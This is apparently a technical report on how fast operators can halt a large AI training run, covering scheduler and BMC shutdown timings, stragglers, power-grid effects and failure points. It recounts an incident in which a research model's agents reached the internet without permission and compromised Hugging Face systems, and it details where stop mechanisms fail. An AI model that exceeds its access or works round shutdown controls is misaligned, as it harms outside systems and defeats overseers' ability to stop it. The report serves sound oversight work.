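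Cutting the shelves' power also turns off the BMCs, so the operator can't confirm the result by reading `PowerState`. Under Nvidia's restart instructions, the operator waits three to five minutes for the capacitors in the power supplies to discharge, then checks that neither the BMCs nor the operating systems respond on the network. A failed network switch could also make them unreachable, so a power meter gives better evidence. Above the rack, a breaker or switchboard can disconnect a whole row or hall, possibly including storage and network equipment that other customers use.

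### Who can use this route

Companies that rent servers in a cloud normally can't reach the BMCs, even when they have whole machines to themselves. Nvidia's *Network Isolation* states that NICo gives tenants no access to the BMC or to the firmware that starts the server, and blocks their traffic from reaching the management networks. A tenant with control of a BMC could interfere with the machine after another customer had rented it.

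This separation depends on how the provider has built its network. Nvidia's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* calls for a dedicated management network that connects the BMCs to the site's controller. Nvidia also supports a simpler layout in which a BMC and its server's operating system share one network, and the provider has to block access between them by other means. Software with administrator rights can also send commands to the BMC through a direct connection inside the server. NICo restricts this connection on servers that have a suitable control.

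A developer training on rented machines can cancel its own job through the scheduler. Under NICo, it can also request a power operation on the machines it rents through the provider's software. If that software isn't working, or the developer wants `ForceOff` sent directly to the BMCs, it needs help from the provider's staff. The developer and provider should agree in advance who may ask for this, how the staff will verify the request, and which racks belong to the run.

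The provider doesn't need the developer's cooperation to cut the power. To prevent accidents, NICo requires an administrator who restarts a machine that a tenant is using to acknowledge explicitly in the command that it will disrupt the tenant's work. A provider that writes its own emergency script for such commands has to include this acknowledgement and test the script on a machine in use, since a test on an idle machine wouldn't show that the acknowledgement was missing.

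## How long does each method take across tens of thousands of accelerators?

With a prepared script, an operator could probably terminate the example run in about one minute through Slurm, or about four minutes through Kubernetes with its default limits. Switching off all 4,096 nodes through their BMCs would take five or six minutes. These estimates combine default settings, published tests and assumptions. Papers and posts by Google, Meta, ByteDance, OpenAI and Amazon about their clusters report start-up times, recovery times and tests with simulated work, but none gives a measured time for stopping a frontier training run.

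### Adding up the stages

The time from a first alert to a stopped run is the sum of several stages:

*response time = deciding + stop time*

*stop time = reaching the control plane + spreading the order + grace period + killing + dealing with stragglers*

The sum of the stage times is how long the last node takes to stop. Under Kubernetes, for example, the first pods end before thousands of others have received their deletion requests, but the last pod goes through every stage in turn.

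The table estimates each stage for the example cluster. "Documented" figures follow from a default setting or a published rule.

| Stage | Slurm | Kubernetes, default limits | Kubernetes, at a rate Google measured | BMC power-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Up to 1,800 s (documented) | Up to 1,800 s (documented) | Up to 1,800 s (documented) | Up to 1,800 s (documented) |
| Reaching the control plane | 15 s (assumption) | 15 s (assumption) | 15 s (assumption) | 15 s (assumption) |
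| Spreading the order | 2 s (assumption) | 205 s (documented) | 10 s (measured) | 320 s (assumption) |
| Grace period | 30 s (documented) | 30 s (documented) | 30 s (documented) | None |
| Killing | 5 s (assumption) and 8 s (documented) | 5 s (assumption) | 5 s (assumption) | Included in each request |
| **Stop time, healthy nodes** | **60 s** | **255 s** | **60 s** | **335 s** |
| Dealing with stragglers | 60 s (assumption) | 60 s (assumption) | 60 s (assumption) | 900 s (assumption) |
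| **Stop time, every node** | **120 s** | **315 s** | **120 s** | **1,235 s** |
| **Response time** | **32 min** | **35 min** | **32 min** | **51 min** |

The 1,800 seconds for deciding is OpenAI's 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts.

Fifteen seconds is enough to log in and run a script that blocks restarts and then sends the stop order. An operator who first has to find the right account, or work out which job is the training run, could easily need ten minutes, which is longer than all the later stages combined under Slurm or Kubernetes.

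The two-second figure for spreading a Slurm order holds only if every node in the tree responds. A relay that accepts the message and then hangs can add about 10 seconds.

In Slurm's killing stage, the kernel first takes a few seconds to end the ranks and release their accelerator memory. The nodes then report to the controller, and Slurm spaces out these reports so that they don't all arrive together. The EpilogMsgTime setting allows 2,000 microseconds per node by default, which comes to 8.2 seconds for 4,096 nodes. The cluster in SchedMD's support ticket *user-provided epilog does not always run* used the same value.

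If the ranks exit promptly on SIGTERM, the grace period shrinks to a second or two, and Slurm's time falls from 60 seconds to about 32. An operator can save the same amount of time by sending SIGKILL immediately, regardless of how the ranks handle SIGTERM.

### Tests on very large Kubernetes clusters

The 205 seconds under Kubernetes come from a default limit of 20 deletions a second. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes a much faster test on a cluster of 130,000 nodes running a changing mix of simulated AI work. When more important jobs arrived, the queueing add-on Kueue preempted 39,000 pods in 93 seconds, or about 419 pods a second. This is 21 times the default limit, and at that rate 4,096 pods would take about 10 seconds.

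During this phase, the cluster created and deleted an average of 745 pods a second. This figure is less useful for estimating how long a stop takes because it also includes the pods of the incoming jobs.

Google ran the test in an experimental mode, with twice as many nodes as it officially supports, and replaced Kubernetes' usual database with one based on its Spanner system. A company running standard Kubernetes in its own data centre might not reach 419 deletions a second. But the example cluster is about 30 times smaller than Google's, and at 100 deletions a second, still much faster than the default, all the requests would go out in 41 seconds.

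An earlier Google test gives a similar result. In Massri and Przychodzeń (2025), in *GKE at 65,000 nodes*, a simulated inference service shrank from 65,000 pods to 15,000 in about three minutes. That is roughly 278 pods a second, which would clear the example run in 15 seconds. The nodes had no accelerators, and each container only ran the command `sleep`. Such a container has no accelerator memory to release and no checkpoint to save, so the test measures how fast Kubernetes handles the requests but reveals little about how fast real ranks die. (A `sleep` command running as process 1 ignores SIGTERM, so the three minutes may include a full grace period.)

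Amazon tested a cluster of 100,000 nodes, which could hold 800,000 Nvidia GPUs. *Under the hood*, by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, gives no rate for deleting pods, but reports that terminating all 100,000 cloud servers took 70 minutes. At that rate, about 24 servers a second, terminating 4,096 would take just under three minutes. Starting the servers had taken 50 minutes. The test was a routine scale-down, so Amazon may be able to terminate servers faster in an emergency.

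Confirming a stop on a cluster that large also takes time. In Amazon's tests, 99% of requests to list objects finished within Kubernetes' target of 30 seconds, so an operator might wait up to that long each time they list a run's remaining pods.

The methods also respond differently to growth. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 12,500 nodes of eight, about three times as many as the example. Keeping the other assumptions the same gives these stop times for healthy nodes:

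| Method | 4,096 nodes | 12,500 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm | 60 s | 77 s |
| Kubernetes, default limits | 255 s | 675 s |
| Kubernetes, at Google's rate | 60 s | 80 s |
| BMC power-off, 64 at a time | 335 s | 995 s |

Slurm takes hardly any longer as nodes are added, because the order to stop spreads through a tree. The default Kubernetes controllers and a BMC script work through a list at a fixed rate, so three times as many nodes take nearly three times as long.

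### How the BMC estimate changes

The time to send power-off requests to every BMC depends on three inputs:

*time = (nodes ÷ requests at a time, rounded up) × seconds per request*

For the example cluster, 4,096 ÷ 64 = 64 rounds, and 64 rounds of 5 seconds take 320 seconds. Each row below changes one input:

| Change | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 320 s |
| 5 requests at a time, Ansible's default | 820 | 4,100 s (68 minutes) |
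| 256 requests at a time | 16 | 80 s |
| 2 seconds per request | 64 | 128 s |
| 10 seconds per request | 64 | 640 s |
| 8,192 nodes, as with Nvidia's GB200 trays | 128 | 640 s |

The 64 requests at a time and the 5 seconds are assumptions, and operators should replace them with timings from their own machines. They give a rate of 12.8 nodes a second, about half the rate in Amazon's test. That test offers only limited support for the estimate, because Amazon terminated cloud servers through its own software and didn't send requests to BMCs directly.

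The number of requests at a time is the easiest of the three inputs to change. Each request is a short message, so one computer can probably keep hundreds open at once. An operator can do little to shorten the time a BMC needs to cut the power and report that it is off.

BMCs that don't respond can lengthen the process considerably, depending on how the script schedules its requests. Suppose four BMCs don't respond and the script waits 60 seconds for each. If it sends requests in batches of 64, waits for each batch to finish, and the unresponsive BMCs fall in different batches, four batches take 60 seconds instead of 5, and the total rises from 320 to 540 seconds. If it starts a new request whenever one finishes, the unresponsive BMCs add at most 55 seconds.

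A technician then has to go to those four nodes. The 900 seconds listed in the table assumes that the technician is already in the building and knows which racks to look for. At an unstaffed site, or at night, this could take hours.

### Slurm clusters that are slow to report

On some Slurm clusters, clean-up takes longer than killing the ranks. In *nodes lingering in completion*, Henderson (2022) describes setting up Slurm on about 1,000 nodes. Small jobs cleared quickly, but after jobs that used every node, some nodes stayed in the completing state for over a minute. When he removed the epilog script, the nodes became idle very quickly.

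A year later, another message in slurm-users' *nodes lingering in completion* reported the same delay on a different system, with an epilog that did nothing but still took 45 seconds on one node. According to the log, almost all of that time was spent looking up the name of the user's account, before the script started. The lookup was probably slow because many nodes were querying the same account server at once, which would also explain why small jobs didn't have the problem.

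Epilogs for individual ranks can also be slow. *Large overhead for --task-epilog* (O'Cais, 2026) reports that adding an empty task epilog to a step with 64 ranks increased its running time from 1.7 seconds to 66. That is about one second per rank, as if Slurm had run the epilogs one after another. If each node in the example cluster ran the epilogs for its own eight ranks this way, they would add about eight seconds.

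These delays come after the ranks have exited, so the run is already over, but the operator can't yet confirm it. A 45-second delay raises the Slurm estimate from 60 to 105 seconds, and in the meantime the operator can't tell nodes with real stragglers from the thousands of others that are still completing. During planned maintenance, operators can measure the delay by cancelling a job that fills the cluster and timing how long each node takes to report. A test on ten nodes may not reveal the problem.

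### How many stragglers to expect

Suppose one node in 1,000 fails to stop cleanly. A stop across 4,096 nodes would then leave an average of 4,096 × 0.001, or about four, stragglers. The chance of having none is 0.999^4096, or about 1.7%, so nearly every stop would leave at least one.

| Share of nodes that fail to stop | Average stragglers among 4,096 nodes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41 | Practically zero |
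| 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 66% |

If each node independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to stop cleanly, a cluster of 12,500 nodes will have 12.5 stragglers on average and about a 1 in 270,000 chance of having none. For a 95% chance of having none, the failure rate per node would have to be about 1 in 244,000.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and ordinary breakdowns during the stop would not produce that many stragglers. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the example cluster would have about 0.03 new faults in five minutes. Most stragglers would have to come from nodes that were already faulty when the order went out, or from problems the stop itself causes, such as thousands of ranks writing checkpoints at once.

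The operator may not know about the faulty nodes beforehand. By default, the controller marks a node as down after 300 seconds without a response. It contacts nodes at half that interval, or every 150 seconds, according to SchedMD's *Large Cluster Administration Guide*, so a node that failed two minutes before the order to stop may still appear healthy.

Preparing for eight stragglers would be enough in about 98% of stops if nodes always failed independently, but some failures affect many nodes at once. Suppose that in one stop out of 100, the shared file system fails and leaves 1,000 nodes with processes that SIGKILL can't end. The average number of stragglers would rise from 4 to about 14, although the other 99 stops would look the same as before. An operator therefore needs a plan for four stragglers and another for 1,000, and the second is essentially to power off part of the cluster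 through the BMCs.

Slurm takes about a minute and a half to drain a node whose processes won't exit. In Markuske's log of a single-node job, Slurm sent SIGKILL at the start but still took 91 seconds to drain the node, close to the 90 seconds in rvasquez2's log. The controller resent the termination order after 80 seconds and drained the node 11 seconds later.

An operator doesn't have to wait for this. In the estimate for Slurm, the healthy nodes have reported after 60 seconds, and the few that haven't are probably stragglers. The operator spends the next 60 seconds looking up their BMCs, sending `ForceOff` and checking that the power is off. If 1% of BMCs are out of reach, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of four stragglers also needs a visit.

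Some of the nodes on Slurm's list may have stopped running their jobs. In *cgroup/v2*, Pierre (2026) replied to an administrator whose nodes were drained with "Kill task failed" about once a week, when a user stopped a workflow and many jobs ended together. The administrator's logs suggested that the jobs had stopped but Slurm had trouble removing their cgroups. Pierre also said that a node stays drained even if its job ends later. In an emergency, switching off such a node does no harm if nobody else is using it.

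### Halted long before terminated

A synchronous run halts soon after it loses its first ranks, so all three methods halt it within about a minute. They differ mainly in how long they take to finish:

| Method | Run halted by | Healthy nodes stopped by | Every node stopped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | 47 s | 60 s | 120 s |
| Kubernetes, default limits | 65 s | 255 s | 315 s |
| BMC power-off | 40 s | 335 s | 1,235 s |

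These are upper limits, and they include 20 seconds for the surviving ranks to reach an exchange that needs a dead rank. Under Slurm, ranks that ignore SIGTERM can keep training until SIGKILL arrives at 47 seconds. The BMC method takes the longest to finish but halts the run first, because it has no grace period and the first 64 nodes lose power after about 20 seconds.

If the goal is to stop the model from learning more, the first column matters most, and four stuck nodes matter mainly because operators still have to confirm the stop and recover the machines. The last column matters when the goal is to stop a model from acting, because a single generation worker can keep running without the others.

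The order in which nodes are listed can change the first column when a run consists of independent replicas. Suppose the example run has eight replicas of 512 nodes each, and a script switches the nodes off in numerical order, 64 at a time. It reaches the eighth replica 280 seconds after its first request. Including the 15 seconds to reach the BMCs, that replica might keep training for about 320 seconds. If the script's first batch instead includes eight nodes from each replica, all eight replicas halt within 40 seconds. Switching off all the nodes still takes just as long.

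### Automatic stops at computing centres

Supercomputing centres have stopped large jobs on short notice for years, usually to save electricity. The best-documented case is the K computer, which ran at the Japanese research institute RIKEN until 2019. It had 82,944 nodes, about 20 times as many as the example cluster.

The K computer exceeded its power limit several times in the 2013 financial year, according to RIKEN AICS's *System Operations and Development Team* (2016). Each time, RIKEN risked having to pay more for a higher limit in its electricity contract, so its staff developed a way to stop jobs in an emergency. In *Operation of the K computer and the facility*, Shoji calls this a safety valve and explains that the monitoring system automatically kills the job if power use exceeds the limit.

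*Energy and Power Aware Job Scheduling and Resource Management*, by Koenig, Maiterth and colleagues, draws on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to describe how RIKEN's system chose which jobs to stop. The system cancelled the job with the most nodes, checked power use again, and repeated this until power fell below the limit. Such a rule would normally cancel a frontier training run first. Node count is only a rough guide to power use, though, and RIKEN AICS used temperature sensors in the racks to estimate each job's power draw.

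The RIKEN system made its decision without waiting for a person, so its response time would have been almost entirely technical. None of these accounts gives the time between exceeding the limit and the end of the job. Koenig and colleagues note that centres generally requeue jobs stopped for power reasons, to run when demand is lower. An operator who used this mechanism for a safety stop would have to disable requeueing.

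ABCI, another Japanese centre, has a procedure for stopping work at a government's request. Its *Request for Your Cooperation in Saving Electricity* (2022) told users of its AI supercomputer that the centre would switch off nodes in phases if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry asked it to save power. It would switch off idle nodes first. It might then switch off nodes with running jobs, in which case users would get back the points they had spent on computing time.

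A centre that doesn't have to hurry gives users much more time. In September 2026, a driver update caused GPU errors on several nodes of a cluster in Tokyo. According to the Institute of Science Tokyo's *Emergency Maintainance of Compute Nodes (2026-09-07, Completed)* (2026), staff blocked new jobs from 10:35, began restarting nodes at about 15:00 and finished at about 18:40. Those eight hours included reinstalling the old driver, so they are a poor measure of how fast the centre could have ended the jobs.

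### How long it takes to decide

During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took far longer to decide than any of the methods above takes to carry out an order. The incident involved evaluation runs, not a single large training run. OpenAI published the dates in a technical report in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff linked it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required |
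| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI took an affected internal server offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | The models' agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the evaluation runs |
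| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to the attack and took its first containment measures |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | Staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

Containment came 23 days after the June alert. On July 19, the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Raising Kubernetes' deletion rate from the default to Google's would save a little over three minutes, equal to about 1% of that delay.

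The last entry resembles a straggler, except that it was a whole workload. OpenAI says that checkpoint received little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. Slurm and Kubernetes can list the nodes that still hold processes from a given job, but they can't identify a job that nobody knew was using the model. Finding it took nine days longer than the first round of containment.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before the June alert. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' activity was. On either account, the delay came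 from how people interpreted the alerts, so a faster way of stopping the runs would not have shortened it.

OpenAI's August rule for highest-priority alerts would have required responders to pause the runs by 12:33 if they couldn't clear the July 19 alert within 30 minutes. They began stopping the runs about five hours after that. The rule might not have covered this alert, however, because OpenAI wrote it for its monitoring of models' reasoning, and the alert came from a cybersecurity tool.

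The June alert is a harder case for the rule because responders investigated it and reached a conclusion, so a deadline alone might have changed nothing. However, under the rule, responders must show that the alert is false, and they couldn't have, because the activity was real. They had only judged that it didn't justify a stop. If the alert had received the highest priority, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so its effect depends heavily on how OpenAI assigns priorities.

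With a 30-minute limit on deciding whether to stop a run, the decision still accounts for about 94% of the response time under Slurm and 85% under Kubernetes with default limits. An operator could shorten the response by freezing a run as soon as a serious alert arrives and investigating afterwards. A 30-minute freeze loses as much training time as discarding half an hour of work since the last checkpoint. One false alarm a month would waste about 0.07% of the training time, and one a day about 2%. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how often the monitoring is wrong, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its highest-priority alerts.

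## What happens to the power supply when a whole cluster stops at once?

When a training run halts, its accelerators go from nearly full power to nearly idle within seconds, even though every node is still switched on. In the example cluster, this cuts demand by about 22 megawatts (MW). A large electricity grid can absorb that, and ordinary crashes probably cause similar drops several times a day. A sudden stop is riskier at sites that generate their own electricity, or if one order stops several very large sites together.

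### The size of the drop

Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). The equipment that supplies it loses about a tenth of the power, so killing the processes cuts the load on the grid by 667 watts per GPU (600 ÷ 0.9), or 21.9 MW for 32,768 GPUs. The idle GPUs still draw about 3.6 MW, so switching off the nodes afterwards has a much smaller effect.

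According to Meta's planning figures in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026), a data centre with a 150 MW supply can support about 108,000 H100s. At that ratio, a larger site with a 400 MW supply could support about 288,000, and stopping them all would cut demand by about 190 MW, nearly half of the site's supply. Cooling demand would fall too, though more slowly. Newer GPUs each draw more power, but fewer of them can run on the same supply.

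Stopping the nodes in batches does little to soften the drop in power in a synchronous run, because the remaining GPUs wait once a rank dies, and a waiting GPU uses much less power than one that is computing. Kubernetes may take 205 seconds to delete all the pods, but most of the power draw will have disappeared within the first minute. The same applies to the delays between batches in power-control tools.

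### Swings and crashes in normal training

Training makes power demand rise and fall even when nothing goes wrong. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes these swings using data from a large job on H100s. The GPUs draw close to their maximum power while computing, but can drop close to idle power while they exchange gradients or save a checkpoint. These drops can come every second or only every few tens of seconds. In the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

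The main risk the paper describes is resonance. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and a load that repeatedly rises and falls at one of those frequencies can cause a large oscillation. Most of the swings in the H100 job were at 0.2 to 3 hertz (cycles per second), and long transmission lines resonate below 1 hertz. The paper also describes possible damage to turbine shafts, but according to its figures these resonate at about 7 hertz and above, so they overlap less with the measured swings.

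Choukse and colleagues cite a January 2019 incident in which the output of a faulty power-station unit in Florida swung by about 200 MW. The resulting oscillations caused no serious disruption, but they ended only when the unit went out of service. No training run was involved, and the paper documents no damage from training, though known physics implies that it is possible. A stop order lowers demand only once, so it can't drive an oscillation as the faulty unit did.

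Crashes are a closer comparison. At the failure rates Meta has reported for different runs, the example cluster would have roughly nine to 17 interruptions a day. Each would reduce demand on the grid by roughly 22 MW for several minutes, unless the operator had installed something to prevent the drop. Choukse and colleagues list recovery from failures among the causes of power swings. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* quotes Meta as saying that training its Llama models could cause instant fluctuations of tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid".

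Neither account describes any damage from a crashed run. Companies might not publish such damage, but large runs crash so often that a serious and regular problem would probably have come to light. This is good evidence that stopping one run does not regularly cause serious damage, but weaker evidence about stopping every job at a site, because crashes rarely do that.

### How grids have coped with larger losses

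A much larger loss of demand occurred on July 10, 2024, when a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres responded by taking about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops grid reliability standards.

The data centres' own protection systems caused most of this. Some of them count voltage dips and switch the site to backup power, typically after three dips within a minute. About 1,260 MW of load switched over at the third dip and didn't return to the grid for hours.

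The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal level, and grid operators disconnected equipment that had been supporting the voltage. NERC concluded that neither rise was large enough to threaten reliability.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when another line fault led data centres in Virginia to disconnect about 3,800 MW of load from the grid. PJM, which operates the grid there, says the first disconnections raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM brought the balance between generation and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability.

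In both events the data centres switched to backup power, so the events show how a grid copes with lost demand but not what happens inside a site when training stops. If the rise in frequency is proportional to the lost load, stopping the 400 MW site would have raised the eastern grid's frequency by about 0.006 hertz. A 400 MW drop in demand would not be unusual. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two data-centre reductions above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

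Ten such sites stopping together would remove 1,900 MW of demand, more than in the 2024 event and half as much as in 2026. The grid would probably cope, but if the sites were close together, the rise in voltage might make other data centres disconnect. An operator planning to stop several sites should discuss this with the grid operator beforehand.

NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) found that none of its reliability standards limits how quickly a large load may change its demand. Grid operators regularly report the largest generator they could lose, but the standards don't require the same analysis for loads.

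In May 2026, NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* asked grid companies to collect the fastest rate at which each computing site expects its demand to fall. It also asked them to study the loss of many such loads at once and to set up direct communication with the sites. The companies had to reply to the alert but don't have to take the steps it recommends. NERC's guideline on reducing the risks, published the same month, is also voluntary, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*.

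In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit the first of a set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through a disturbance to follow in 2027.

Direct communication is useful during a stop because grid operators need to know whether the demand will come back. NERC's assessment describes how grid operators may take generators offline after a sudden drop in demand, and how the frequency then falls when the load returns. A recovery loop that restarts a run a few minutes after the stop could cause this. Once the cluster operator has blocked a restart, they should call the grid operator and report that the load will stay off.

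### On-site generators and cooling

A site that makes its own electricity without a grid connection has far less to absorb the drop. When demand falls, the generators speed up until their controls reduce the fuel. Before the controls react, the frequency rises at about this rate:

*rise per second = 60 hertz × (power lost ÷ generator capacity) ÷ (2 × H)*

H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full rated power. If the example cluster ran on 60 MW of turbines with an H of 4 seconds, losing 22 MW of load would raise the frequency by 60 × (22 ÷ 60) ÷ 8, or about 2.75 hertz, in the first second. The loss of 1,500 MW of load in 2024 raised the eastern grid's frequency by less than 0.05 hertz in total.

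If the controls react too slowly, the protection systems will disconnect the generators. Everything at the site that lacks a battery then loses power, possibly including the file servers and the BMCs that the operator needs to confirm the stop. The 60 MW and 4 seconds are assumptions, and none of the grid events above involved such a failure. A site with its own turbines would have to survive the same drop whenever a run crashes, so its engineers should already have designed for it. Batteries help, and SemiAnalysis reports that xAI installed Tesla's large Megapack batteries at its Colossus cluster in Memphis.

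Liquid cooling also has to adjust, because an idle H100 gives off only a seventh of the heat of a busy one. The pumps should keep running, since the chips and coolant are still warm and other machines in the hall may still be working. NERC's review notes that cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage disturbances, so a large drop in demand could conceivably raise the voltage and trip the pumps. The coolant could also get too cold before the controls respond, causing moisture to condense on the pipes. Both problems are conjectures, but training runs crash often enough for operators to check how their own cooling responds.

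### Three ways to smooth the drop

Utilities may limit how quickly a site's power demand can rise or fall, in megawatts per second, and how much of its variation occurs at frequencies that could cause resonance. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods of meeting such limits, and the methods behave differently when someone kills the run.

The first is software that gives GPUs pointless calculations whenever their activity drops. The paper's version, Firefly, can hold a GPU at its full rated power and slows training by less than 5%. Meta has a similar program, which can draw nearly 800 watts on each GB200 GPU. Ardestani and colleagues write that developers turn it on with a single environment variable, which suggests that it runs inside the training job. If so, killing the job also stops the program, and power demand falls all at once.

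The second is built into the accelerators. On Nvidia's GB200, operators can set a minimum power level, a delay before power starts to fall, and a rate of fall in watts per second. According to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, if the work ends abruptly, driver software detects that the GPU is idle and turns on a "power burner". This keeps the GPU drawing constant power in case the work resumes. If it doesn't, the burner gradually reduces the power and then switches off.

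This wastes energy. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a training run used 10.5% more energy when the minimum was set to 90% of the GPU's rated power. The feature also wears out with use, so each GPU tracks how much of the feature's life remains.

The third way is to store energy in capacitors or batteries, which charge when the GPUs need less power and discharge when they need more. This works well for the short swings within a training step but poorly for a complete stop. Nvidia's newer power supplies store 65 joules per GPU, but spreading the H100's drop of 667 watts evenly over five minutes would take about 100,000 joules (½ × 667 × 300), some 1,500 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage in the racks for the swings and the GPUs' own controls for starting and stopping. A large battery for the whole site could also absorb the energy if it wasn't already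 full.

### Halting at once and reducing power slowly

How long a gradual reduction takes depends on the rate the utility allows. Rates differ from one utility to another, so the ones here are only illustrations:

| Permitted rate of fall | Example cluster (22 MW) | 400 MW site (190 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW per second | 22 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 10 MW per minute | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 2 MW per minute | 11 minutes | 95 minutes |

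If the run keeps training while power is being reduced, the full reduction time adds to the stop time. Nvidia (2025) describes a test in Phoenix in which a cluster took 15 minutes to cut its power by 25% to help the local utility on a hot day. At that pace, cutting power completely would take an hour. That may be fine for planned maintenance, but it is far too slow if a model is attacking other systems.

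With the power burner, the operator can kill the run as quickly as before, and the GPUs then reduce their power over the next few minutes without doing any training. Only the power-off has to wait. To spread a drop of 600 watts over five minutes, the operator would set each GPU to reduce its power by 2 watts per second. This would waste about 0.9 megawatt-hours across the whole example cluster, which would cost around $90 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

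The evidence that this works comes from Nvidia's description and a test on GB200s. In the test, Choukse and colleagues ran an artificial workload and then let it end. They don't report killing a frontier run this way. An operator can check whether it works by killing a large test job and watching the site's power meter.

The burner needs main power and a working driver. Killing the processes through a scheduler leaves both in place, but `ForceOff` cuts the main power, so the node's demand disappears at once. On a site with a strict limit, the operator should kill the run first and wait for the power to fall before switching off the nodes. The operator can switch off a few stragglers without waiting, because stopping the 32 accelerators in four nodes removes only about 21 kilowatts.

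Older GPUs such as the H100 lack this feature. If the run consists of independent replicas, the operator can stop them one at a time. With eight equal replicas and 30 seconds between stops, demand would fall in steps of 2.7 MW, and the last replica would stop three and a half minutes after the first. If the run is synchronous, the operator has to either accept the full drop or let the run train for longer. On a large grid, a 22 MW drop is too small to justify delaying an urgent stop.

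The burner also makes power readings misleading. For several minutes after a successful stop, the GPUs may draw almost as much power as they did in training, so the operator can't tell from a meter whether the run has ended. Until the power falls, the operator has to rely on the nodes' lists of running processes and the traffic between the GPUs.

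## What must still be working for a stop order to take effect?

A stop order passes through several of the operator's systems before it reaches a node, and a fault in any of them can block it. The scheduler and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) use mostly different equipment, so one route may work when the other doesn't. At many sites, though, both depend on the same login service, name service and administrators. In three large outages between 2019 and 2024, engineers at Google, Meta and OpenAI lost some of the tools they needed to repair their systems.

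### The scheduler's chain

An order sent through a scheduler needs each of these to work:

| Dependency | In Slurm | In Kubernetes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff login | An account that may cancel the job | An account that may delete or suspend it | Nobody can give the order |
| Control plane | slurmctld | The API server and controllers | The order reaches no nodes |
| Stored state | slurmctld's saved files | A database called etcd | The control plane may not start |
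| Cluster network | The same in both | The same in both | Nodes that are cut off keep running |
| Node agent | slurmd | The kubelet | That node keeps running |
| Container runtime | Often not used | Always used | That node's containers keep running |
| Kernel | Linux | Linux | Some processes survive SIGKILL |

A fault in any component in the first three rows can keep the order from reaching any of the example cluster's 4,096 nodes. Components in the last three rows usually fail on one node at a time, leaving some nodes running after the others have stopped. If processes survive SIGKILL, Slurm can run a program that the administrators choose, such as one that reboots the node, according to a guide that Debian distributes with Slurm.

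Kubernetes depends heavily on etcd. In a support article, Broadcom describes an API server that crashed repeatedly because the etcd program on its machine was missing. Microsoft explains in its troubleshooting advice that even a healthy etcd can slow down if a faulty program keeps creating objects without deleting them.

Microsoft also describes a deadlock in which a webhook blocks the creation of pods that the control plane needs, and the API server can't reach the webhook until those pods exist. Microsoft's solution is to delete the webhook's configuration. If a site uses a webhook to let only its safety team resume a suspended run, an engineer who deletes the configuration could remove this restriction without realising it.

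SUSE's *Slurm* lists only the controller and the node agents as mandatory parts of Slurm. A standby controller and an accounting database are optional. If the database service is down, the rest of Slurm keeps working but `sacctmgr` doesn't, according to SchedMD's *Upgrade Guide*. An operator then can't block new jobs by setting an account's limit to zero, but can still close the partition with `scontrol`.

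A standby controller helps if the main one fails, but both need access to the same saved state. In *How to configure a Backup controller* (Sveinsson, 2018), SchedMD's support staff explain how to move that state to a network file system. If the training run saves its checkpoints to the same file system, one storage failure could disable both controllers and leave ranks that SIGKILL can't end.

### Jobs that keep running without a scheduler

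Running jobs usually continue when the control plane fails. While Slurm's controller is down, Slurm accepts no new jobs and starts none from the queue. SchedMD says that upgrading Slurm doesn't interrupt running jobs unless the upgrade exceeds a time limit. Michael Hinton, who answered Sveinsson's questions for SchedMD, also expected running jobs to continue. In his tests, a job that ended while the controller was down could still appear to be running after the controller came back. An operator who kills the ranks by other means while the controller is down therefore has to check the nodes directly.

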